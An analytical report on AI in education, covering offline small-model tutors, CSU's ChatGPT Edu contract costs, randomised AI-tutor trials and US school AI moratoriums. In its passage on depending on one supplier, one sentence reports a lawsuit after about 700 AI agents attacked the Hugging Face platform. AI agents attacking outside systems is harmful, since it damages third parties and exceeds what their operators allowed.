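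The World Bank promotes tools like these as "small AI", which its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Big AI, by contrast, needs huge amounts of computing and specialised staff. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, argues that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

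The distinction is useful for budgeting, but the Bank applies it to two different things, one of which is the size of the model. A World Bank slide (2026) defines small AI as lightweight models for weak devices with little or no connectivity. LLMersion fits that definition, as does Nuru, an app that farmers in Kenya use to diagnose crop disease from a photograph without a continuous connection.

"Small AI" can also refer to the size of the task. The World Bank's *The binding constraint on AI in education is not technology* gives an example from Latin America in which four teachers wrote questions based on pupils' common mistakes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used those questions and a 225-page textbook to produce 3,950 diagnostic questions, which experts reviewed. The work took six weeks. The Bank calls this small AI, although the model it used was one of the largest on sale.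 UNU's *Small AI, Big Results* likewise counts Rori as small AI, although its model runs in a data centre.

The World Bank says that lightweight tutors have produced gains comparable to an extra year of schooling. Rori's results could support that claim, but Rori uses a cloud model and prewritten lessons, so its results do not show that a 3-billion-parameter model on a laptop can teach. A ministry offered "small AI" should ask whether it works without a network connection.

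### What a school gives up by going offline

A small model makes more mistakes than a frontier one. Defenders of small models reply that many schools would otherwise have no tutor at all. That is fair where there is no connection, but a wrong grammar rule can still do harm. A better answer is Rori's design, which an offline tutor could copy. People write and check the lessons in advance, and the model only interprets what pupils type.

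Language is a harder problem. LLMersion's dictionary covers only English and Chinese. Its other parts can accept new languages, but somebody has to find a suitable voice, speech recogniser and translation model for each. Devex's *Why AI can’t transform classrooms until it learns local languages* argues that most models cannot handle the local languages of poorer countries, and small models generally support fewer languages than large ones. Fine-tuning on material such as Malawi's Chichewa recordings could help.

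A cloud provider can correct a fault for every pupil overnight, but somebody has to update each offline laptop. Schools could copy updates from a memory stick, and LLMersion keeps the tutor's instructions in text files that are easy to replace. Guo and colleagues also expect users to have AI rewrite the program. That suits an enthusiast at home, but a school could end up with a different version on each laptop. Rewriting the code would probably also require a large model in the cloud.

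Future upgrades depend on companies continuing to release open-weight models, and the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. But no company can withdraw a model that a school has already downloaded, and pupils' recordings never leave the laptop.

The offline tutor probably also uses more energy than a cloud tutor. A data centre can serve many people each time it reads the model's parameters from memory, while a laptop does that reading for one learner. In an hour of study, the laptop uses 15 to 60 Wh. A tablet uses about 5 Wh, plus another 5 Wh in the data centre for 20 answers at Google's median. The offline tutor therefore uses 1.5 to 6 times as much energy, all of it from the learner's own supply. If each cloud answer used ten times Google's median, the cloud total would be about 53 Wh and most of the difference would disappear.

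### One Laptop per Child

Governments have given pupils $200 laptops before. One Laptop per Child distributed them in more than 40 countries, and Peru bought them on a national scale. In a randomised trial in 318 rural Peruvian schools, the programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After 15 months, mathematics and language scores had not improved. A separate trial of laptops at home also found little academic benefit.

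The IDB (2025) explains that the researchers went back because the benefits might have taken longer to appear. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) followed 531 schools using ten years of records. They found no significant effect on academic performance, completion of primary or secondary school, or university enrolment. They also found some evidence that fewer pupils moved up a grade on time. Pupils became better at using computers, but their teachers did not, despite some training. Teachers also made little use of the laptops in lessons.

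Guo and colleagues conclude that the laptops lacked software that could do a teacher's work, and that such software now exists. The first claim is plausible, since no program on those laptops could hold a conversation or correct a sentence. But the trial did not compare good software with bad, so it cannot show that software was the problem. Cueto and colleagues instead point to teaching and suggest that schools needed more support in using the laptops.

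The AI trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone are consistent with both explanations, because pupils there had a capable model but also scheduled sessions, a trained teacher and a partner. LLMersion is designed for a learner alone at home, with nobody to make sure they practise, and Ghahramani puts typical completion of voluntary educational software at 5 per cent. LLMersion would have a better chance in a supervised school lab. A trial there could give some classes LLMersion and others the same laptops with recorded readings and printed exercises, which would show whether the AI itself helps.

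## California State University: one licence for a whole public system

In 2025 California State University (CSU), a public system with 22 campuses, bought the paid version of a chatbot for everybody. Most of its students already have the device, connection and power supply that the pupils in Benin City and Port Loko needed to use a chatbot, but some cannot afford the paid version.

### The contract and its renewal

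CSU signed its first contract with OpenAI on 17 January 2025, according to DeHoyos's *A dirty secret in disguise*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper. The contract, which CSU announced in February, gave more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities. Axios' *Nearly 500K students across California get access to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI called it the largest deployment of ChatGPT by any organisation in the world. CSU paid $17 million for 18 months and did not invite competing bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

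ChatGPT Edu allows more messages than the free version and has stronger tools for reasoning, data analysis and programming. It also has different rules on data, and Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ* explains that OpenAI does not train its models on what CSU students and staff enter.

In May 2026 CSU renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, or $39 million in total. CSU had more than 470,000 students by then (Local News Matters, 2026). The new contract should run until June 2029, a year before a student who enrolled in autumn 2026 would finish a four-year degree.

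### The cost per person and per account

CSU reports how many people have activated an account, but not how many use one regularly. The Orion, the student newspaper at the Chico campus, put the number of activated accounts at more than 140,000 in September 2025. A year later, about 47 per cent of students and staff had activated an account, according to *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026). That is about 250,000 people.

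| | First contract | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 months | 3 years |
| Cost per year | $11.3 million | $13 million |
| People covered | 523,000 | 533,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $21.67 | $24.39 |
| Activated accounts | 140,000 | 250,000 |
| Cost per activated account per year | $81 | $52 |

The yearly price rose 15 per cent at renewal, but the cost per activated account fell by more than a third because many more people had signed up.

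An individual subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, nearly ten times the cost per person. This comparison flatters the licence, since most of those 533,000 people would never have bought a subscription. A stricter comparison asks how many subscriptions CSU could buy for the same money:

$13 million ÷ $240 = 54,000 subscriptions

The licence is cheaper than individual subscriptions if more than 54,000 people, about 22 per cent of those with an activated account, make real use of the paid features. If only a fifth of account holders do, the licence costs $260 for each of them, and CSU would have spent slightly less by paying for subscriptions on request. CSU could settle the question by publishing how many people use their accounts each month.

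### A much lower price for a neighbour

In November 2026 the University of California (UC), the state's separate ten-campus research system, signed its own agreement with OpenAI. The agreement costs $1.2 million for the year from 1 December, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). It covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff and includes Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). That comes to $2.12 per person, less than a tenth of what CSU pays.

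The two agreements may not include the same amount of use. UC Davis, one of the ten campuses, renewed an earlier contract for its own staff. According to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*, the price fell by 40 per cent, but OpenAI added daily limits and a weekly allotment of credits. At the University of Colorado, basic accounts are free to users, but CU Boulder warns that advanced or heavy use may cost extra. If UC's agreement works the same way, its campuses could pay much more than $1.2 million.

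Even so, a tenfold difference is hard to explain by limits on heavy users alone. At UC's rate, CSU would pay about $1.1 million a year. CSU agreed its price six months earlier and fixed it for three years. The fixed price protects CSU if prices rise, but if they keep falling, it will overpay until 2029. Competitive bidding, or a clause matching any lower price OpenAI gave another public university, would have limited this risk.

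### The case for buying it for everyone

CSU says it is investing in AI to expand access, promote responsible use and prepare graduates for work. A UC spokesperson made the equity argument more directly, telling the Daily Bruin that "access to AI tools is currently uneven among students" and that the agreement helps students regardless of what they can afford. On this view, students who pay get better explanations, longer sessions and more practice with tools employers want, while those who can't pay reach message limits partway through an assignment.

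Two Chico State professors, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, made a similar case for CSU's contract in an opinion piece quoted by Local News Matters. They added that without the contract, students and staff would put personal data and unpublished research into less secure products. This second point is strong because it applies even to people who are content with the free version's answers.

The evidence that poorer students were falling behind is weaker. In CSU's 2025 survey, 95 per cent of respondents had used an AI tool and 84 per cent had used ChatGPT, so the licence had little of the access gap left to close, at least among respondents. Any gap was between the free and paid versions. The published figures don't show who pays for AI or break down its use by family income. CSU could find out more by asking students what they paid before they had a CSU account, and by checking whether those on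 federal grants for low-income families activate their accounts as often as others.

A universal licence is also an untargeted way to help students who can't pay. The same $13 million could instead buy full-price subscriptions for about 11 per cent of CSU's students. But applying for help takes effort and can be embarrassing, so the students who most need a subscription might not ask for one. Lecturers also can't build an assignment around a tool unless the whole class has it.

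### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is the budget. CSU faces $144 million in cuts, and the state deferred a planned 5 per cent funding increase to 2027. The licence's yearly fee equals 9 per cent of the cuts. Assuming a lecturer costs $130,000 a year with benefits, cancelling the licence would pay for 100 lecturers, or between four and five per campus. A department that has just lost a lecturer could reasonably prefer to have the lecturer back, even though cancelling would not fix CSU's budget. CSU has not published any measurement of what students gain from ChatGPT Edu, so there is no good evidence on which choice would help them learn more.

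Many faculty members also object to the product. In January 2026 they delivered a petition for cancellation, complaining that ChatGPT Edu is "not designed, trained, or optimized for education". Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, argued that general chatbots are poorly suited to a university's work of producing reliable knowledge with cited sources. Her colleague Martha Lincoln worried that CSU implies the chatbot is safe by distributing it, although lawsuits claim it has contributed to suicides and psychological harm. Taiyo Inoue, who teaches mathematics at the system's maritime academy, replied that these dangers are a reason for faculty to be involved rather than stay out of it.

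Inoue's reply would be more convincing if CSU had involved them from the start. An officer of the Cal State Student Association, which represents the system's students, was shocked to learn of the first contract from an announcement, according to KPBS's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). UC seems to have repeated the mistake. Susannah Scott, the chair of its Academic Council, complained that faculty representatives heard of the final decision an hour before the public did. She wrote that faculty disagree about the deal itself, but that the council is united in its concern about how UC made the decision.

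The student association made a more practical complaint about teaching in February 2026. It told CSU that some professors encourage the use of AI while others penalise any sign of it, which causes "confusion, fear, and mistrust". A student can therefore be penalised for using the free account the university provides. CSU has promised clearer guidance and more training. The University of Colorado gives accounts only to people who have completed its training. That probably puts some students off, but those who sign up know the rules.

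Depending on one supplier is another risk. CSU also has agreements with Google, Adobe and IBM, but the one with OpenAI is the largest, and three years is long enough for lecturers to build courses around a single product. OpenAI's problems then become problems for CSU too. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to secure its models, after about 700 of its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. A month earlier, students at San Diego State had protested against the contract, as Hyson (2026) reports in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*. CSU could leave more easily if lecturers kept their prompts and course materials in ordinary files that work with any chatbot.

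The environmental objection is weaker for ordinary chat. Garland and Heneghan estimated that an Australian university's use came to 0.87 kWh per student. At that rate, CSU's students would use about 410,000 kWh a year, a tiny fraction of what its buildings use. Much of that would happen without the licence, since most students already used ChatGPT. Programming agents and long reasoning could use enough electricity to strengthen the objection, and a licence that removes message limits encourages both.

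### A service the university runs itself

A university can instead build its own chat website and pay AI companies for the tokens its students use. The University of Michigan has done this since 2023 with U-M GPT, which offers a choice of models and is free to students and staff. Departments that build their own applications pay according to use. Because the university controls the website, it can replace a model without moving everyone to a new product.

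If each of CSU's 250,000 account holders had 100 ten-question sessions a year with Gemini 4 Carbon, the tokens would cost roughly $1.4 million with caching and $3.2 million without it, at the prices used for the ministry's budget. Ten engineers and support staff at $200,000 each would add $2 million, for a total of $3.4 million to $5.2 million, well under half the price of the licence.

The university-run service stays cheaper until use becomes heavy:

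($13 million − $2 million) ÷ 250,000 people = $44 of tokens per person

With caching, $44 pays for about 770 sessions a year, or just over two a day, compared with about 350 a year without it. University students often attach long readings, however, and a 20,000-token article adds 12 cents to a ten-question session with caching, or 80 cents without. If every session included one such article, $44 would pay for only about 250 sessions even with caching. Students who run programming agents could use $44 in days, so the university would need to limit use. It would also risk an unpredictable bill, which a flat fee avoids, and would have to build some features of the commercial product or do without them.

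Both UC and the state's community colleges are discussing expanding their own AI services to save money and keep data secure, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). At $2 per GPU per hour, CSU's yearly fee would rent about 740 GPUs around the clock. That is probably enough to serve ordinary chat from an open-weight model to a system of CSU's size, though many of the GPUs would sit idle in the summer and students might prefer the stronger commercial model.

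### Free offers that end

AI companies also give students temporary free access to their paid plans. In spring 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Plus free to college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May, which covered little more than final examinations. Google made a more generous offer that spring, giving American students who signed up free use of its paid Gemini plan, with two terabytes of online storage, until the end of the 2025–26 academic year.

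When such an offer lapses, students can pay about $20 a month or return to the free version, which has tighter limits on the best models and on features such as long research reports. Those who took Google's offer also lost the extra storage, and anyone using more than the free 15 gigabytes had to delete or move files before uploading new ones. The change is hardest on students who can't pay, who had also benefited most from the free access.

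A free offer lets students try the tools before the university commits to them, at no cost to the university. But each student accepts a consumer product on the company's terms, so the university has no say over data or when access ends. A lecturer planning an autumn course in spring can't rely on students still having access. For the company, the offer is a cheap way to win customers who may start paying once they are in the habit of using the tools.

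### What a small college would pay

OpenAI negotiates the price of ChatGPT Edu, and a small college has much less to offer it than a system with half a million people. The best guide to the price of a single account is UC Davis, which sells accounts to its faculty and staff but not to students. It used to charge $240 a year, the same as an individual subscription, and now charges $144. The table shows what a college with 2,000 students and 400 staff would pay at the different rates.

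| Rate | Per person per year | Bill for 2,400 people |
|---|---|---|
| UC's systemwide agreement | $2.12 | $5,100 |
| CSU's renewal | $24.39 | $58,500 |
| UC Davis, single account | $144 | $345,600 |
| Individual subscription | $240 | $576,000 |

A college that buys single accounts can buy them only for the people who want them. If that were 47 per cent, as at CSU, it would pay about $162,000, still nearly three times what it would cost to cover everyone at CSU's rate. A college of this size might not even get UC Davis's $144 price, because UC Davis is a large campus. Small colleges would do better to buy together, as the campuses of a state system do, or to share a university-run service where the bill depends on use rather than bargaining power.

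### Whether access alone helps

The case for a universal licence assumes that students with access will use it and learn more. The University of Maryland tested this with its own AI tutor before offering the tutor to all 40,000 of its students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

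The trial took place in autumn 2025 with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then used a lottery within each group to decide who would get the tutor for their classes. Fifteen instructors got it, and the others taught as usual. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a student asked a question, software searched the materials the instructor had chosen and gave the relevant passages to the model. The tutor answered directly by default, but instructors could set it to guide students towards the answer instead.

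The figure of 0.37 SD comes from groups in which instructors taught the same course. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD and less certain, according to a revised version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Students with access also used the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation in quizzes, discussions and assignments there fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university, one of the groups an equity policy is meant to help.

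Hardly anyone used the tutor, however. Only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever opened it, and about 40 per cent of those did so just once, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* In an average class of 79, that means 12 students tried it and five of them never came back. If the whole effect came from those who used it, the loss for each would be:

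0.37 ÷ 0.15 = 2.5 SD

That would take an average student to the bottom 1 per cent of the class, which is not believable for a tool that many students opened only once. Either access harmed students who never used the tutor, or the two groups of classes differed in some other way.

The second explanation seems more likely. Instructors set the grades themselves, and with only 15 in each group, a few strict markers could shift the average. They also decide how many online quizzes and discussions a course has, so the fall in participation may partly reflect how they taught. A lottery evens out such differences on average, but not reliably with so few instructors. Liu and colleagues respond, in a passage Bartanen quotes, that readers must take the wider AI environment into account. An official tutor might, for example, have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. But students in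 both groups could already use other AI tools, so the trial does not compare students who had AI with students who had none.

The findings on use are more reliable than those on grades. Liu and colleagues classified students' requests and found that 74 per cent sought information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent involved practice or test preparation, and less than 1 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors had the tutor set to guide students instead of answering at the end of the term. Students with lower school grades generally used the tutor more than those with the highest, which is encouraging for equity, but they mostly got quick answers.

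Other university trials have found gains where AI was part of a planned activity. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an effect of 0.32 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers compared each class's results with those from earlier terms, mostly using supervised paper examinations, where a chatbot could not help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) found that access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD among 334 students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. These students had an immediate reason to study, which many of the Maryland students lacked for most of the term.

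Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who commissioned the trial and is one of its authors, said it produced no clear findings and that the university needs to learn how to support such tools before turning one on. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the wider launch remains on hold. CSU can no longer hold back access, but it could still run a useful trial. It could choose a few hundred large classes by lottery, pay their instructors to build ChatGPT Edu into weekly practice, and compare their supervised exam results with those of classes that have only the licence. At $5,000 per instructor, 200 instructors would cost $1 million, less than a month's share of the licence fee.

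## Schools in the United States: wide use, unequal support

In American schools, teachers mostly began using AI on their own, before anyone had written rules or offered training. For *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), Campos and Singleton surveyed 1,254 school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. The principals reported that teachers were using generative AI in 6 per cent of schools in June 2022 and 90 per cent by June 2025.

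The 90 per cent figure is a share of schools. Principals estimate that about 37 per cent of their teachers plan lessons with AI and 28 per cent use it for grading and assessment. The 6 per cent figure is doubtful because ChatGPT came out only in autumn 2022 and principals were answering from memory more than three years later.

Support has grown more slowly than use. By June 2025, 64 per cent of schools had given staff some training in AI, but 58 per cent had no written policy in force. Only 24 per cent had a licence for an AI tutoring program. Nearly half of principals encourage pupils to use AI within clear rules, and almost as many discourage it without banning it. Pupils use it mainly for homework help and drafting essays.

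Guidance matters because a chatbot can do harm without it. *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (Korchevskyi, 2026) describes an experiment with about a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students solved more practice problems with both ordinary ChatGPT and a version set up as a tutor. But in an exam without AI, those who had practised with ordinary ChatGPT did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version avoided this harm.

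### An index of AI integration

Campos and Singleton distinguish schools where teachers happen to use AI from schools that have organised its use. They call organised use "integration" and measure it with a seven-part index.

| Part of the index | What raises a school's score |
|---|---|
| Written policy | Having one, and covering at least three of five listed topics |
| Pupils' use | Encouraging it, with clear rules |
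| Teachers' use | Having started earlier, between 2022 and 2025 |
| Principal's own use | Using AI for more of four administrative tasks |
| Future plans | Expecting extensive use within three years |
| Tutoring | Holding a licence for an AI tutoring program |
| Training | Having trained staff by June 2025, with an extra point for better training |

They put the seven scores on a common scale, average them, and rescale the result so that the average school scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

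Only the policy, the tutoring licence and the training in the index are forms of support. The other parts record how much people use AI, expect to use it or encourage it, so a school that thought carefully and decided to discourage pupils' use would score lower than one that welcomed it. However, Campos and Singleton also built an index from the three forms of support alone, and the gaps between schools remained.

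A bigger worry is that the principals who answered may not be typical. The researchers wrote to more than 70,000 principals, and fewer than 2 per cent replied. To see whether this distorted the results, they offered guaranteed payments of $5, $10 or $20 to principals chosen at random. The payments raised the response rate from 1.3 per cent to between 1.8 and 1.9 per cent, and the gaps stayed about the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but 98 per cent of principals did not reply even when offered the larger payments, so the most overworked may be missing from every group.

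### How large the gaps are

Schools score between 0.07 and 0.11 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in pupil disadvantage, depending on whether the measure is subsidised school lunches, test scores or neighbourhood income. For lunches, one standard deviation is about 27 percentage points in the share of pupils who qualify. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and private schools lag further behind ordinary public schools.

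| Compared with an average school | Difference in the index | Percentile, if scores follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| One SD more disadvantage | 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower | 46th to 47th |
| Charter school | 0.23 to 0.33 SD lower | 37th to 41st |
| Private school | 0.39 to 0.44 SD lower | 33rd to 35th |

The gap by disadvantage is small. Disadvantage is associated with about 1 per cent of the variation in scores between schools (0.11 squared), so a school's poverty level is a very poor guide to its score. The expected difference is only 0.36 SD even between a school where no pupil qualifies for a subsidised lunch and one where every pupil does.

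The result for private schools also shows that a low score need not mean a shortage of money. Some of these schools may want their pupils to use less AI, as Campos and Singleton acknowledge. Nobody has yet linked the index to test scores. For each standard deviation increase in a school's score, its principal is about 12 percentage points more likely to believe that AI has improved learning, but this may be because people who believe in AI are more likely to invest in it.

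### Why bigger budgets may not close the gap

Some things go with a much higher score. Principals who believe that AI has improved learning run schools that score 0.5 SD higher. Schools with a teacher who champions AI score about 0.2 SD higher, and so do the 13 per cent that spent federal pandemic-relief money on AI, by about 0.25 SD. But a factor that predicts the score explains the gap between rich and poor schools only if it is more common in one group than in the other:

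contribution to the gap = effect on the score × difference in how common the factor is

If 40 per cent of both rich and poor schools had a champion, champions would raise each group's average by 0.08 SD and add nothing to the gap. If the shares were 45 per cent of rich schools and 35 per cent of poor schools, champions would add 0.02 SD to the gap. The survey's results are close to the first case. The gap by disadvantage hardly changed when Campos and Singleton compared schools with similar beliefs, leadership, budgets and reported obstacles.

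District size was the exception. Among schools in districts of similar size, the gap was 0.07 SD instead of 0.11 SD, or about 36 per cent smaller. Spending per pupil explained little more of the gap.

A likely reason is that much of the work costs about the same whatever the size of the district. A district that pays one person $100,000 a year to check AI tools, write the rules and organise training spends $50 per pupil if it has 2,000 pupils and $1 if it has 100,000. A small district will probably leave the job to its principals, and companies have less reason to send it a salesperson or a trainer. District size can explain part of the gap only if disadvantaged schools tend to be in smaller districts than otherwise similar schools.

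The estimate is rough because a change of 0.04 SD is about as large as the standard error of the gap, and nearly two-thirds of the gap remains unexplained. Large size can also be an obstacle. Gonzalez writes in *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?* that high-poverty schools in Chicago's public system struggle to get AI tools because the system is so large. Still, if fixed costs are the obstacle, a state could help small districts more by sharing checked tools, model policies and trainers than by giving every school a little extra money.

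Gonzalez teaches English learners at a high-poverty school near Chicago, where staff recently reported little or no use of AI in their daily work. Being asked to use it without training felt like one more obligation. Gonzalez also describes telling pupils to use AI responsibly and warning them in the same speech that software will check all their writing for it. The district now has a committee and a seven-step plan. Such work can take years. FutureEd's *Digital Trailblazers* (2026) follows one school with low-income students through three and a half years of this work, including questions about cheating, privacy and the role of teachers.

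### An AI tutor in Tennessee

Hamilton County, Tennessee, provided an AI tutor together with lesson time and supervision. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, reports a trial in 18 of the county's middle schools from 2024 to 2026. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Pupils could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but does not supply answers.

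The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the 18 schools, these included other mathematics software, so the trial compares two kinds of remedial lesson and cannot isolate what Khanmigo added.

| | Effect in SD | Where an average pupil would end up |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 | 51st percentile |
| Second year | 0.08 | 53rd percentile |
| Both years combined | 0.06 | 52nd percentile |
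| Second year, for pupils who took part throughout | 0.14 | 56th percentile |

The 95 per cent interval for the two years combined runs from about −0.01 to 0.13 standard deviations, so a small gain is likely but not certain. The difference between the two years could be due to chance, although pupils practised more in the second year.

The 0.14 SD comes from the same kind of division as the figure for pupils who completed 12 hours in Sierra Leone. Pupils left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis, because dropping the most successful pupils would have spoiled the comparison. In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades spent 61 per cent of their terms in the sessions:

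0.084 ÷ 0.61 = 0.14 SD

The 0.14 estimate assumes that pupils gained nothing from the programme in the terms after they left. If they did benefit, the true effect of taking part is smaller. Khan nevertheless treats 0.14 as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy, which did not design or run the trial. For a district, the intent-to-treat effect of 0.06 to 0.08 is the better guide.

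Pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week on average but seldom messaged the tutor, Khanmigo, though 96 per cent tried it at least once. In the second year, for which there are detailed records, the typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39% |
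| A click on a suggested prompt | 24% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 15% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 13% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9% |

The gains seem to come from practice. They were about 0.007 SD per hour, while an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. Among pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more was not linked to greater improvement once the researchers took skills into account.

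Oreopoulos told the news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils sent no more messages than before, so inconvenience does not seem to be the obstacle. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to step in during practice, but the trial ended too early to test this change. Low use is not limited to Tennessee. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program in which pupils averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended hour.

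Stronger pupils gained more in Sierra Leone, but Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in gains between pupils with higher and lower starting scores. Their trial could have detected only a large difference, and it included only pupils who had needed remedial help.

### What districts pay

The licence in Tennessee cost about $15 per pupil a year, and this was the only extra cost because the district already had the teachers, rooms and timetable. Intensive human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year and costs several thousand dollars per pupil. If it costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 SD, each 0.1 SD costs $1,000, compared with about $24 for the Tennessee programme. But a district cannot match the larger gain from tutoring by buying more licences for the same pupil, so a pupil who is far behind may still need a human tutor.

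There is little public data on what districts spend on AI overall. The cost is real for institutions, although Aniefuna (2026) notes in *Can Schools Afford an AI-First Future?* that free and cheap versions for individuals make the question of cost sound strange. The average school in Campos and Singleton's sample has about 590 pupils, so licences at $15 per pupil would cost about $8,900 a year. Campos and Singleton treated a technology budget of $5,000 under the principal's control as a sign that a school had money available, but that budget would cover only 333 pupils.

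Training could easily cost as much as the licences. A school that pays its 40 teachers $50 an hour for four hours of training would spend $8,000. Schools that skip the training save nearly half the first year's bill, which may be one reason use has spread faster than support.

Philanthropy will pay for some of this. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion for AI tools, of which $400 million will go to education in the United States and abroad (Lake, 2026, *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools*). Even if the foundation spent all $400 million on the roughly 50 million public school pupils in the United States, it would come to $8 each, about half the price of a year's licence. The money will do more good if it pays for evidence that every district can use.

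Some teachers told Lake that the spending could widen the divide it is meant to close, because schools also need resources to train their staff. The foundation replied that it will try the tools in schools with many low-income students, combine them with teacher training, and have independent researchers evaluate them before it expands their use. This plan is a good answer if the evaluations include a comparison group that gets the same practice time and training without the AI.

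### New York and Los Angeles stop

On 2 September 2026 the country's two largest school districts stopped most pupils from using generative AI at school. New York City's one-year moratorium applies from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade (about age 13). It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and the city makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, English learners and pupils on career courses such as computer science.

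Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five supervised pilots, most of which have strict limits. For example, a class may use Edia, a mathematics coach, for no more than 20 minutes a week. All high school students will have two 45-minute lessons a year on AI's risks, biases and effects on careers.

Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils for the school year. Before that, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship, K-12 Dive reports. The decision surprised even the school board, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

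Both districts had banned ChatGPT soon after it appeared but softened their positions within a year. This time, organised parents and teachers are pushing for restrictions. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that New York's draft rules in March left most decisions to individual teachers, and that the city withdrew them after protests. Lifting the new restrictions would probably meet similar resistance.

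### Protection or a wider gap

Mayor Zohran Mamdani defends the pause by saying that "children need teachers and human connection in order to learn and grow". On this view, companies should show that a product helps before schools give it to children. Some supporters want to go much further. One New York teacher told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers need protection too, because people use chatbots as a substitute for therapy. Fairplay's *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026) repeats the campaign group's call for a five-year ban in all schools.

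The evidence on learning provides some support for the pause. The Turkish experiment shows that an unrestricted chatbot can leave students worse off, and the Tennessee trial suggests that pupils who lose an AI tutor learn nearly as much if they keep their practice time. Neither study included primary pupils, but there is so little evidence that young children benefit that a year's delay is unlikely to set them back much.

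Opponents of a pause point out that pupils will keep using AI at home. EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026) cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, in which more than half of the teenagers whose school had blocked an AI tool switched to a personal device. Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media supports a pause for now, but compares bans to abstinence-only sex education and wants schools to teach AI literacy alongside any ban. Jaime Casap, who used to promote education at Google, objects that a general ban treats a reading tool like a chatbot, and he worries most about disadvantaged pupils.

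Korchevskyi cites a Pew Research Center survey in which one in five teenagers from families earning under $30,000 did all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7 per cent in families earning $75,000 or more. This makes it less clear that wealthier children will pull ahead by using AI more. The children who use AI most heavily at home may also be those least likely to have a parent or a paid tutor checking what they learn from it. Blocking AI at school does not reduce their use at home, and it removes a teacher's chance to teach them to use it better.

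This objection is much stronger for teenagers than for seven-year-olds, so New York's age limit is easier to defend than the Los Angeles block. But even New York promises most high school students only 90 minutes of lessons on AI a year, which is very little for someone who uses a chatbot every evening.

Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that enforcement will be difficult because companies are building AI into so many ordinary school programs. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York has been switching off AI features in 38 of them without naming the programs.

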